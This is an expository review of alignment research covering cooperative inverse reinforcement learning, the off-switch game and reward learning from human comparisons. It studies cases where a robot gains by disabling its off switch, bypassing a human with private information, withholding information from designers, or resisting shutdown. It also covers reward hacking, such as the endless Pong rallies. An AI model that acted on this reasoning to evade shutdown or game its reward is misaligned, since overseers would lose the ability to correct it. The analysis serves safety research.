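A human who knows how the robot will respond is really choosing between three totals:

| She makes | The robot makes | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 90 staples | $92(1 - \theta)$ |
| 1 of each | 50 of each | 51 |
| 2 paperclips | 90 paperclips | $92\theta$ |

The first two totals are equal when $\theta = 41/92$, or about 0.446. Between that point and $\theta = 51/92$, she should make one of each instead of two staples.

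If $\theta$ is 0.49, for example, two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1, so she gives up 0.02 on her own turn by making one of each. But the robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50, instead of 90 staples, worth 45.9, so she gains 4.1 on its turn. This proves the paper's third theorem, that in some games the best response to a robot that expects expert demonstrations is not an expert demonstration.

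The robot in this case concludes that $\theta$ is exactly 0.5 when it is really 0.49, but the human has still got it to make what she wants. If the robot later learns the rule she is actually following, its belief becomes accurate and its choices stay the same, so each player's policy is then a best response to the other's.

The theorem is only an existence claim, and the gain in the example is small. Averaged over all values of $\theta$, the total reward is 69 if the human demonstrates like an expert and about 69.3 if she takes the robot into account.

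The assumption can do much more damage in other games. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a human and a robot building one of two shapes out of blocks. To build shape A, the next block must go at the side. To build shape B, it can go at the side or on top. The human wants A and puts her block at the side. A robot that assumes expert demonstration reasons that someone who wants A would always do this, while someone who wants B would do it half the time. If its initial probability for A was $b$, its new probability is

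$$\frac{2b}{1 + b}$$

which is 0.4 if $b$ was 0.25. The robot still thinks B more likely and finishes building B. If the human puts her block on top, the robot builds B as well. Whenever $b$ is below one third, she has no move that will get her shape A, and acting more rationally does not help. Lazarski and Fisac call such a robot incorrigible in the short term.

A robot that expects the human to teach it would instead infer that a block at the side means A, because someone who wanted B would have put the block on top to make that clear. Malik and colleagues found the same kind of signalling in their kitchen task. In one optimal solution, a human who wants tomato soup starts with tomatoes, and one who wants a sandwich does nothing on her first turn. This wastes a turn, but it lets the robot infer that she does not want soup. In their tests, the optimal pair always prepared the right recipe,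 while a robot using IRL, paired with a human who ignored its need to learn, failed up to half the time.

### The grid experiment

It is easy to work out the human's best demonstration when she has only three actions. For larger problems, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues devised an approximation. They assumed that reward is a weighted sum of *features* of the state, such as closeness to certain landmarks, with $\theta$ supplying the weights. A robot using IRL will then try to reproduce the feature totals it saw in the demonstration, so the human should show it the totals that she wants it to aim for. She chooses the path $\tau$ that maximises

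$$\phi(\tau)^\top \theta - \eta \, \lVert \phi_\theta - \phi(\tau) \rVert^2$$

Here $\phi(\tau)$ is the path's feature totals, and the first term is the reward she earns along the way. The second term penalizes paths whose totals differ from $\phi_\theta$, the totals the robot would expect on average from someone with her preferences. The number $\eta$ sets how much she cares about teaching compared with earning reward.

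"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" compared expert and instructive demonstrations on a grid. A simulated human steered the robot for the first half of the game, then the robot restarted from a random cell and acted alone. An expert demonstrator went straight to the cell with the highest reward and stayed there, so the robot learned little beyond that cell's location. In the paper's illustrated example, an instructive demonstrator visited both areas of high reward.

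The experiment used 500 randomly chosen values of $\theta$ in each of two settings, one with 3 features and one with 10, and tried both kinds of demonstration on every value. The main measure was *regret*, the reward that the robot lost by acting on its estimate of $\theta$ when it could have acted on the true value. The June 2016 version of the paper printed the averages, and Hadfield-Menell (2021) reprinted them in his doctoral thesis, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*:

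| Features | Demonstration | Regret | Distance between inferred and true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Expert | 11.3 | 9.7 |
| 3 | Instructive | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 10 | Expert | 16.1 | 15.3 |
| 10 | Instructive | 4.3 | 13.3 |

The final version replaces the table with a bar chart and reports that instructive demonstrations did better on all three of its measures, with F statistics above 962 and p < .0001. The remaining measure compared the behaviour that the inferred and true rewards would produce. An F statistic compares the variation that a factor explains with the variation left over, so values this high make chance a very unlikely explanation. The regret figures are more informative, because F statistics do not measure the size of the improvement and tend to rise with the number of trials, which is easy to increase in a simulation.

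With 10 features, instructive demonstrations cut regret by almost three quarters, even though the inferred rewards were only slightly closer to the true ones. As in the paperclip example, the human improved the robot's behaviour without accurately conveying what she wanted.

A further test varied how rational the robot expected the human to be. Regret was lowest when the robot expected her to be good but imperfect. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from her actions, while one that expects perfection cannot tell her value of $\theta$ from the many others that share the same best path.

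The human in these experiments was simulated, and its method was built around the robot's algorithm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues nevertheless concluded that designers should expect experienced users to demonstrate in ways that help the robot learn, even if they earn somewhat less reward. Malik and colleagues later found some evidence that people do teach this way, in a small pilot study that they called "very preliminary".

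### Employers, employees and robots

Economists have long studied a similar problem in firms. A *principal*, such as an employer, sets incentives so that an *agent*, such as an employee, will do what the principal wants. These incentives often reward the wrong behavior, as the management scholar Steven Kerr described in his 1975 article "On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B". Hadfield-Menell and colleagues borrowed these terms and defined the players as "human or principal" and "robot or agent".

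"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" also explains why its game is cooperative by contrasting robots with employees. Employees have desires of their own, so an employer who knows exactly what she wants still has to motivate them. A robot has no such desires, so if its designers could write down the right reward function, they could simply program it in. The paper argues that misalignment in AI comes entirely from the principal knowing something the agent doesn't.

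Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, qualified this. A contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 does not specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. Lawyers and economists regard such gaps as routine and largely unavoidable, and they argued that the same is true of gaps in reward functions. Once designers have started an AI system with the wrong reward function, its payoff differs from theirs, so their interests conflict after all. The system might, for example, withhold information to influence how the designers rewrite its rewards. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield credited Omohundro with first observing that an AI's goal is its stated reward function, which may not be what people want.

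This means the game in the 2016 paper describes a robot whose designers have already succeeded in giving it the human's reward as its payoff. The mathematics still holds, because the paper defines the robot's payoff that way.

### What the players already know

The human in a CIRL game knows exactly what she wants from the start, and her preferences never change. This fits King Midas, who knew that he wanted to eat but stated his wish badly. The game does not model people who are still finding out what they like.

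Hadfield-Menell studied that case in his thesis, using simulated humans who learn which of several options is best by trying them. How much the robot helped depended on whether it had the right model of how they learn. One robot was trained with humans who repeat a choice after a success and switch after a failure. It increased the reward of such humans by 3.75 but reduced the reward of another kind of learner by 1.19.

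A more basic objection is that people may not have a reward function at all. *The Specification Trap* (2025) draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that some human values are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale can rank them. CIRL allows the robot to be unsure which $\theta$ is correct but assumes that one of them is, so if Berlin was right, the robot is trying to estimate something that does not exist.

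Both players also know $\Theta$ and $P_0$, which someone has to supply. Designers of a CIRL robot must write down a set of candidate reward functions that includes the right one, though they don't have to say which it is. If $\Theta$ leaves out something the human cares about, the robot cannot learn it from any demonstration. Hadfield-Menell's thesis shows, in a related model where a person gives the robot orders, that such an omission may lead the robot to keep making mistakes indefinitely.

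The largest assumption is that the human and the robot can coordinate in advance. An optimal policy pair is the best they could do if they agreed on both policies before the human saw $\theta$. The robot needs this agreement because what it can infer from an action depends on the human's policy. If the human makes two staples whenever $\theta$ is below 1/2, the robot can infer an average $\theta$ of 1/4 from seeing two staples, but if she does so only when $\theta$ is below 1/3, the average is 1/6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues said that programming both players to follow a joint policy is "clearly infeasible in reality", and left the problem of how the players might arrive at one to future work.

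The thesis gives an example of how badly this can go. A human can demonstrate a task by either of two equally good routes, and the robot will later have to decide whether to cross lava, which she may like or dislike. She could use her choice of route to tell the robot whether to cross. But the left route could mean either "cross" or "don't cross", and the two conventions are equally good. If the human follows one and the robot follows the other, the robot will always do the opposite of what she wants.

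In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), including Russell, who co-wrote the original paper, studied how two players could develop a convention by playing many rounds. They gave the first efficient algorithms with a guarantee: over time, the players will earn on average at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. They also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which most complexity theorists think is false. The players do not have to agree on a joint policy in advance, but the human, too, has to follow one of the algorithms.

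## The off switch recast as a decision under uncertainty

The robot in a CIRL game receives the same reward as the human, but it still might not let her switch it off. If it is confident that it knows what she wants, it may expect to serve her better with the switch disabled. *The Off-Switch Game*, by the same four researchers as the CIRL paper, uses a very small CIRL game to find out when a robot would leave the switch enabled.

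### Act, stop or wait

The robot is considering one action, and it moves first. It can act at once, bypassing the human, for example by disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off. Or it can wait, which means telling her what it proposes to do and leaving the switch in working order. If it waits, she either presses the switch or lets it go ahead. The action is worth $U$ to her, which may be negative, and a robot that is off is worth 0. Both players receive the same payoff:

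| The robot | She presses the switch | She does not press it |
|---|---|---|
| waits | 0 | $U$ |
| acts | $U$ | $U$ |
| switches itself off | 0 | 0 |

The human knows $U$, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. Such uncertainty usually doesn't change how a robot behaves. In an MDP, an agent unsure which of several reward functions is correct can use their average if it cannot learn more about them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues pointed out that an off switch breaks this condition, because a person's decision to press it is evidence about $U$.

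They measured the robot's incentive to wait by

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0)$$

Here $\pi(U)$ is the human's policy, the probability that she lets the robot go ahead when the action is worth $U$ to her, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the robot's beliefs about $U$. The first term is the value of waiting. The second is the value of the robot's better alternative, either acting, which is worth $\mathbb{E}[U]$, or switching itself off, which is worth 0. The robot should wait if $\Delta$ is positive but not if it is negative.

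Suppose $U$ is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and stopping is worth 0. A rational human lets the robot go ahead when $U$ is +10 and presses the switch when it is −10, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. This gives $\Delta = 6 - 2 = 4$.

Now suppose that she decides by tossing a coin. Waiting is then worth half of 2, or 1, so $\Delta = 1 - 2 = -1$ and the robot does better by disabling the switch. A switch that goes off with a fixed probability regardless of $U$ never gives the robot an incentive to wait, because waiting is then worth only a fraction of $\mathbb{E}[U]$, which can't be more than the larger of $\mathbb{E}[U]$ and 0.

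Most people fall somewhere between these extremes. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability $q$, whatever $U$ is, waiting is worth $6(1-q) - 4q$, so $\Delta = 4 - 10q$. In this simple case, the robot should wait whenever $q$ is below 0.4, which means whenever it thinks the human is less likely to make a mistake than it would be by acting.

### The value of asking

Theorem 1 extends the first calculation to any beliefs the robot might have about $U$, as long as the human is rational. Compared with acting at once, waiting avoids the cases where the action would do harm. Compared with stopping, it gains the cases where the action would do good. The incentive is the smaller of these two benefits:

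$$\Delta = \min\bigl\{\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0]\Pr(U>0),\;\; \mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\Pr(U<0)\bigr\}$$

In the example above, the two benefits of waiting are 6 and 4. Neither benefit can be negative, so waiting is never worse than the alternatives. If the robot thinks $U$ could be either positive or negative, both benefits are above zero and waiting is better than either alternative.

The theorem holds even if the robot is almost sure its action is good, although the incentive may then be small. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates this with a version of an example from Russell, in which an assistant called Rob could book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob believes the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is therefore worth 40 on average. If Rob asks, there is a 90% chance that Alice will approve, in which case the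 booking is worth 45 on average. Asking is therefore worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, and $\Delta$ is only 0.5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called this reasoning "exactly analogous" to a standard result in decision theory about the value of information. I. J. Good proved a version in 1967, showing that someone who maximizes expected utility never lowers it by looking at free evidence before choosing. In the off-switch game, the evidence is the human's decision, from which the robot learns whether $U$ is positive or negative.

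Neth points out that deferring is not quite the same as learning. Good's decision-maker sees the evidence and then chooses, whereas a robot that waits lets the human choose. The difference does not matter if the human is rational, because the robot would always have followed her answer anyway, but it does matter if her answer might be wrong.

### A certain robot and a toddler

Corollary 1 covers a robot that is certain of $U$. If it is certain that $U$ is +10, acting is worth 10. Waiting is also worth 10 if the human is sure to let it go ahead, but only 9.9 if there is a 1% chance that she will press the switch by mistake. The robot therefore has no reason to either keep or disable the switch if she is rational, but even the slightest risk of error on her part gives it a reason to disable the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this result to argue that a traditional agent, which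 takes its reward function for granted, has an incentive to disable its off switch unless the human is perfectly rational.

A robot could know the human's preferences exactly and still be uncertain of $U$, because she might know some fact about the world that makes its plan disastrous. It would therefore still need an off switch.

*The Off-Switch Game* uses a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone as its main example of a robot with a fallible human. Offering the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible, because there is little uncertainty that the car should drive safely to school, and the toddler would probably not understand if something were wrong with its driving. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues added that the same argument would not apply to an adult with a physical disability, because it depends on the passenger's ability to reason.

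To analyze such cases, they assumed that the human is *noisily rational*, meaning that she makes mistakes but is less likely to make costly ones:

$$\pi(U) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-U/\beta}}$$

When $\beta$ is close to 0, she is almost perfectly rational. When it is very large, she is close to tossing a coin. They also assumed that the robot's beliefs about $U$ follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Theorem 2 then gives the incentive to wait as

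$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'] - |\mu|\Pr(C)$$

$C$ is the event that the human corrects the robot by choosing the opposite of what it would have done on its own. If $\mu$ is positive, the robot would have acted, so a correction means pressing the switch. If $\mu$ is negative, the robot would have stopped, so a correction means letting it act. The term $|\mu|\Pr(C)$ is the expected loss from these corrections if they were independent of $U$, as a lightning strike would be.

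The other term is the value of the information in her choice. The slope $\pi'$ measures how much more likely she is to let the robot go ahead when $U$ rises slightly, so its average is a rough measure of her rationality. Multiplying by $\sigma^2$ gives her choice more weight when the robot is less sure of $U$.

The proof uses a standard identity for normal distributions, $\mathbb{E}[U\pi(U)] = \mu\,\mathbb{E}[\pi] + \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi']$. If $\mu$ is positive, subtracting the value of acting, $\mu$, leaves $\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'] - \mu(1 - \mathbb{E}[\pi])$, where $1 - \mathbb{E}[\pi]$ is the probability that she presses the switch. The proof works the same way when $\mu$ is negative.

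For illustration, suppose that driving on has $\mu = 10$ and $\sigma = 1$, and that the toddler has $\beta = 20$. The toddler presses the switch about 38% of the time, almost regardless of how well the car is driving. The information is worth about 0.01 and the corrections lose about 3.8, so the car should not offer the switch. Now suppose the passenger is an adult with $\beta = 1$ and the decision is less familiar, with $\mu = 10$ and $\sigma = 10$. The information is worth about 2.4 and the corrections lose about 1.6, so the car should wait for her answer.

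If $\mu$ is 0, the loss from corrections disappears, and waiting is best for every value of $\beta$ and every positive $\sigma$. A car with no idea whether to drive on or stop would therefore do better to ask even the toddler than to decide on its own.

### The price of doubt

Since uncertainty gives the robot a reason to wait, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested whether a designer should make it as uncertain as possible. In this version of the game, the designer builds a robot for unknown customers. The designer knows how $U$ varies among customers, and the robot receives a noisy estimate of $U$ for the one it serves. The designer can make the robot more uncertain by programming it to treat the estimate as noisier than it is.

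The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. More uncertainty than that continued to raise $\Delta$ but reduced the average payoff. In the toddler example, for instance, if the designer had programmed the car to believe that $\sigma$ was 30 when it was really 1, the car would have offered the toddler the switch, reducing the average payoff by about 3.8.

An uncertain robot also has trouble deciding what to propose. Suppose it has ten possible actions, of which one is worth 10 and the rest are worth −10. A robot that knows which is which proposes the good one and gets 10. A robot with no idea proposes one at random, and a rational human switches it off nine times out of ten, so it does no harm but gets only 1 on average. In the paper's own calculations, the loss was also greater when the robot had more actions to choose from. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues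 concluded that giving AI systems an incentive to accept oversight will probably become harder as their decisions become more complex.

If designers give the robot the level of uncertainty that makes it most useful, whether it leaves its off switch alone depends on how reliable it thinks the human is, so they cannot simply choose how deferential it will be.

### Indifference and uncertainty

Soares and colleagues had tried to make an agent indifferent to its shutdown button by compensating it for what it would lose. In the coin-toss example, this means giving the robot 2 whenever the human presses the switch. Waiting is then worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, the same as acting, so $\Delta$ is 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered the two models analogous, because in both the agent learns nothing from a press about whether its goal is right.

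Uncertainty improves on indifference by giving the robot a reason to keep its switch working. An indifferent agent will not give up any utility to keep its button working, as in the heavy machinery example. With a rational human and $\Delta = 4$, the uncertain robot would give up as much as 4 units of utility to repair a broken switch before acting. It also has no incentive to switch itself off, whereas an agent might have one if its designers set the payoff for shutdown too high.

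The disadvantage is that the robot's obedience now depends on its beliefs. The indifferent agent shuts down when somebody presses the button, whether or not they have a good reason. The uncertain robot leaves the switch working only if it expects the human's judgement to be better than its own. If it is 99% sure that its action is worth +10 and not −10, and thinks the human makes the wrong choice 5% of the time, it will disable the switch. But if it is 99% sure only because of a programming error, people need to be able to switch it off.

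Soares and colleagues had considered uncertainty about the utility function in 2015 and rejected it as a general solution. In their example, programmers tell an agent to maximise the "internal satisfaction" of all humans, expecting that they can express dissatisfaction if it does something alarming. The agent would want to find out whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more. But it would resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop the drugging, because it is certain that satisfaction is the goal.

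Theorem 1 does not answer this objection because the game's assumptions exclude it. The robot's payoff is what the human actually wants, and a rational human uses the switch accordingly. The drugging agent is also uncertain, but about how best to achieve a goal that its programmers misstated. The theorem would apply to a real machine only if its designers made it uncertain about what the human wants.

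The game also leaves out manipulation. The agent that Soares and colleagues studied could affect the chance of a button press, for example by building its mechanical arm. The robot in the off-switch game can disable the switch, but it cannot deceive the human about its plan or talk her out of pressing the switch.

### Uncertainty and interruptibility

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) grouped safe interruptibility with indifference and treated uncertainty as a separate approach. That separation fits the two conference papers, which treat human intervention in opposite ways. Orseau and Armstrong assumed a correct reward function and tried to keep interruptions from influencing what the agent learns about its task. In the off-switch game, the robot does not know the reward, and its only reason to leave the off switch enabled is the information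 in the human's decision.

The papers also address different questions. Orseau and Armstrong asked what a learning algorithm converges to when people keep interrupting it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked whether the best policy for a robot with given beliefs allows a human to switch it off. Their game contains no learning algorithm, and the robot calculates its best move exactly. They called the two sets of results complementary, but neither paper shows that a robot still learning the reward from people will keep accepting interruptions.

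### One decision and one source of information

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared their game to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a simple model that represents many more complicated situations. They acknowledged that their game covers only one decision, and left longer interactions and errors in the robot's model to future work. The restriction to one decision matters because $\Delta$, the robot's incentive to defer, shrinks towards zero as the robot becomes certain of $U$, even if the human is rational. A robot that kept learning about her preferences over a longer period could gradually lose that incentive.

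Another limitation they described as important is that the human's use of the switch is the robot's only source of information about $U$. If the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed to know and then decide whether to act. In the first example, if the human makes the wrong choice 10% of the time, waiting is worth 5. If the robot could find out what she wants by reading her old emails, disabling the switch and reading them before deciding would be worth 6. *The Veto Variable* (2026) repeats this caveat, describing deference as "hostage to the information architecture".

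Later work found other ways the incentive can fail. Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) showed that a sign error in the robot's reward function can remove it. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) found that a robot with private information may do best to bypass even a perfectly rational human. Neth calculated that Rob should book the hotel without asking Alice if the chance that she gives a misleading answer is above about 1.2%.

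## Unstated goals recast as learning from comparisons

The robot in the off-switch game gets one piece of evidence about what a person wants and calculates its best move exactly. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained neural networks on hundreds or thousands of such pieces. The paper contains no theorems and is the only one of the four that bases its argument on experiments.

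"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" starts from the problem that people often cannot write down what they want. To train a robot to scramble an egg, a designer would need a reward function that turns the robot's sensor readings into a score. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) avoids this but needs somebody to demonstrate the task. Few people could demonstrate how to control a body with four jointed legs, though they could still recognise good walking when they saw it.

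A person could watch the robot and supply the reward herself, but a deep reinforcement learning system may need thousands of hours of practice. Christiano and colleagues therefore asked people to judge only a small sample of the behaviour. They trained a neural network, called a *reward model*, to predict those judgements and supply the reward for everything else.

### The loop

The system has two parts that learn, the policy and the reward model $\hat r(o, a)$, which gives a number to each combination of an observation $o$ and an action $a$. Three processes run at the same time:

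1. The policy acts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more of the reward that the reward model predicts.
2. The system picks pairs of clips from the recorded behaviour, each 1 to 2 seconds long, and a person says which clip is better.
3. The reward model learns to fit the person's answers.

The person can choose the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell". A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, and the system discards pairs she can't judge. As the policy improves, it produces new kinds of behaviour, and her answers about them correct the reward model.

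### From answers to rewards

She never gives a number, so the system has to infer rewards from her choices. It assumes that she is more likely to prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Let $R_1$ and $R_2$ be the sums of $\hat r$ over the steps of clips $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$. The predicted probability that she prefers the first is

$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

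This is the Bradley–Terry model from 1952. Chess ratings work similarly, with the difference between two players' ratings predicting who will win. The formula also gives the same curve as the model of a noisily rational human in the off-switch game, with $\beta = 1$ and the difference $R_1 - R_2$ in place of $U$.

If the two clips have summed rewards of 3 and 2, the model predicts that she will choose the first with probability $1/(1 + e^{-1})$, or about 0.73. But people sometimes press the wrong key even when one clip is obviously better. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random, which lowers the prediction to 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 0.71.

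Training then adjusts the reward model to minimise the cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly the predictions fit the answers:

$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum_{(\sigma^1, \sigma^2, \mu) \in D} \Bigl( \mu(1) \log \hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] + \mu(2) \log \hat P[\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1] \Bigr)$$

$D$ is the database of answers. If she chose the first clip, $\mu(1)$ is 1 and $\mu(2)$ is 0, and for a tie both are 0.5. In the example, choosing the first clip adds $-\ln 0.708$, or about 0.35, to the loss. Choosing the second adds $-\ln 0.292$, or about 1.23, because the model assigned it a lower probability.

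The 10% assumption keeps one mistaken choice from distorting the rewards. If the two clips' rewards summed to 10 and 0, the plain formula would give the second clip a probability of about 0.00005. If a person chose that clip by mistake, the loss would increase by 10. With the assumption, the probability never falls below 0.05, so the same mistake adds only about 3.

The person doesn't say which moment made a clip better, so the reward model has to infer this from many comparisons. If the person keeps preferring clips in which an enemy ship blows up, whatever else happens in them, the model can fit those choices by giving high rewards to the explosions. The comparisons don't fully determine the rewards, however. Adding 5 to the reward for every step would not change any predicted preference, since the clips in a pair are equally long. The system therefore adjusts the predicted rewards to have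 an average of zero and a fixed spread before the policy learns from them.

### Choosing what to ask

Most pairs of clips would improve the reward model only slightly. To find useful ones, Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models, each on a different random resample of people's answers. The system drew ten times as many pairs as it needed and showed people the ones on which the three models' predictions differed most. The policy learned from the average of the three models' rescaled outputs.

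Suppose the models give probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 that the first clip in one pair will win, and all give 0.5 for another pair. The system will ask about the first pair, where at least two of the models must be wrong. The clips in the other pair may simply be equally good. Christiano and colleagues called this method a crude approximation and wrote that the system would ideally choose questions by the expected value of the information in the answer. The same quantity gives the robot in the off-switch game its reason to wait.

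### Tests with a hidden score

The main experiments used eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games, each of which already had a reward function. The researchers hid this function from the agent and used it only to measure performance. For comparison, they trained other agents directly on the true reward, and still others on answers from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward.

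"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" also removed clues that could have revealed the goal to the agent. It blacked out the score in every Atari game and the speedometer in the driving game Enduro. In the standard robot tasks, an episode may end when the robot falls over, which gives the agent information about the goal even if it sees no reward. The paper replaced these endings with a penalty in the hidden reward, so that the agent had to learn from the comparisons that falling was bad.

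Most of the human answers came from contractors who did not know how the algorithm worked. For a two-legged robot, for example, they were told to prefer the clip in which its centre moved further to the right, and to use its height as a tiebreaker. They took 3 to 5 seconds on average to compare a pair of clips, so each experiment needed between half an hour and five hours of human time.

With 700 comparisons per robot task, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on all eight tasks, though training was less stable. Human answers were usually at least half as efficient as synthetic ones, and on some tasks equally efficient. With 1,400 synthetic answers, the agents did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggested that the learned reward may be easier to learn from because it also gives credit for behaviour that usually leads to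 high reward later.

On one task, which used a four-legged robot called Ant, human answers did significantly better than synthetic ones, apparently because the instructions told contractors to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright. This useful hint came from the researchers rather than from the contractors' own sense of good walking.

The hidden rewards in the robot tasks were also simple. All were at most quadratic functions of the input features, and Christiano and colleagues noted that an easier method could have learned them. These tasks show that the system can learn complex movements from comparisons, but they provide little evidence about whether it can learn a complex goal.

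The Atari results, with 5,500 human comparisons per game, were more mixed. With synthetic answers, the agent performed nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong, and eventually on Seaquest and Qbert. On SpaceInvaders and Breakout it improved substantially but never reached that level. Agents trained on human answers usually performed about as well as those trained on synthetic answers or slightly worse, and often about as well as those trained on 40% fewer synthetic answers.

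The agent trained on human answers never learned to beat the first level of Qbert, a game about changing the colour of blocks by jumping on them. Christiano and colleagues thought that short clips of the game might be too confusing to judge. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) wrote more bluntly in *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's announcement of the work, that the system "failed to work at all" in a couple of games like Qbert and Breakout.

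In Enduro, the agent trained on the contractors' comparisons beat one trained with the same kind of algorithm on the true score. An agent exploring at random rarely overtakes a car, so the true score seldom gives it any reward to learn from, but the contractors tended to reward any progress towards overtaking.

Every result with human answers comes from a single run, while the other curves average five runs for the robots and three for Atari. Training on learned rewards was also less stable, so a single run is weak evidence about any one task, including the successes on Ant and Enduro. The overall pattern is more convincing because it holds across most of the 15 tasks. For two of the robot tasks, Reacher and Cheetah, one of the paper's authors gave the feedback instead of contractors because time was short, so the evidence that non-experts can train the robots comes from the other six robot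 tasks.

### Goals without a score

The method is meant for goals that have no reward function, and Christiano and colleagues tested it on three. A one-legged robot learned to do a series of backflips from 900 comparisons in less than an hour. A two-legged robot needed 800 comparisons to learn to move forward on one leg. In the racing game Enduro, the agent learned to drive level with other cars from about 1,300 comparisons, although changes in the background disrupted this behavior.

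OpenAI's announcement, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), adds that the backflipping robot practised for about 70 hours of simulated time. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for backflips by hand. It worked, but they found the resulting backflip much less elegant than the one learned from human comparisons.

These demonstrations come closest to the paper's original problem, but they are also its least controlled evidence. There was no true reward to measure performance against, so the results are videos. The researchers gave all the feedback themselves, though DeepMind's post cites backflips as an example of what a system can learn from a non-expert.

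### Taking the system apart

Christiano and colleagues removed or replaced parts of their method one at a time to find out which mattered. The most striking failure came when they collected all the comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, the agent then sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies.

Leike and colleagues explain in the DeepMind post that the policy keeps exploring after the human feedback stops, and reaches situations that nobody has judged. The reward model has to extrapolate to these situations, and where it overestimates the reward, the policy learns to exploit the error. This is reward hacking, one of the five problems in *Concrete Problems*, except that the flawed reward is learned instead of badly written. The King Midas problem remains when the reward function is learned, but people have a chance to correct the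 reward while the agent is still training.

Comparisons worked much better than numerical scores on the robot tasks, where the size of the rewards varied widely. On Atari, neither was consistently better. Clips were more informative than single frames, and shortening them below 1 to 2 seconds saved the contractors little time. The method of choosing which pairs to compare was less successful, since on some tasks the agent did better with random pairs.

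All these tests used synthetic answers, so they cannot show whether the paper was right to ask people for comparisons instead of scores, one of its main design choices. Christiano and colleagues made that choice mainly because they found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. This is plausible, but they report it as their experience and give no measurements.

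### Earlier work and the claim of scale

Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) had already used the basic idea in *APRIL*. Their agent showed its behaviour to an expert, who said whether it was better than the best so far. The researchers were interested in swarms of robots, where it is hard to work out what reward each robot should get for the behaviour of the whole group. The agent learned a linear score based on how much time it spent in each situation its sensors could distinguish. In two tests with a program standing in for the expert, a couple of dozen rankings were enough for the agent to learn to drive an underpowered car up a hill and to choose drug doses in a simple model of cancer treatment.

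The expert in *APRIL* had to judge whole attempts, which could last 1,000 steps. Akrour and colleagues suggested learning from fragments in future, because an expert might like or dislike an attempt for just one part of it. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli already used short clips in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, a NIPS paper from the same year. They assumed that the expert had a target policy in mind and would prefer whichever clip was closer to it. They also chose questions by disagreement, although a program again gave the answers. In one of their four tests, 50 well-chosen questions did as well as more than 500 random ones, but in two others the way questions were chosen made little difference.

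*Programming by Feedback* (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2014) had modelled human error by assuming that a user may misjudge two options of similar quality but makes no mistakes once the difference is large enough. Christiano and colleagues assumed instead that some errors remain however large the difference is.

Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that they built on earlier work and described their key contribution as scaling human feedback up to deep reinforcement learning. The earlier systems of Akrour and colleagues had controlled at most four degrees of freedom, using hand-designed features. The new system controlled robots with dozens of degrees of freedom and learned Atari games from pixels. Christiano and colleagues estimated that they used about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour and colleagues but less than ten times as much human time, because short clips are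 quick to judge.

The discussion section of the NIPS version claims that learning a separate reward model cuts the amount of human interaction by roughly three orders of magnitude. For Atari, the figure depends on whether one counts the answers people gave or the steps they watched. An agent trained for 50 million steps, with 5,500 answers replacing the reward at every step, a saving of about 9,000 times. But each answer involved two clips of 25 steps, so people watched up to 275,000 steps, which reduces the saving to about 180 times. Either way, the saving was enough to make the method affordable. The longer online version puts the cost of an Atari experiment at about $25 for computing and $36 for labour at the US minimum wage.

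*A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) groups the system with other methods that learn a numerical utility function from preferences, which supports the complaint in the NIPS reviews that the work was incremental. But in the survey's overview table, it is one of only two methods with no special requirement, such as a known model of the environment or a discrete set of actions.

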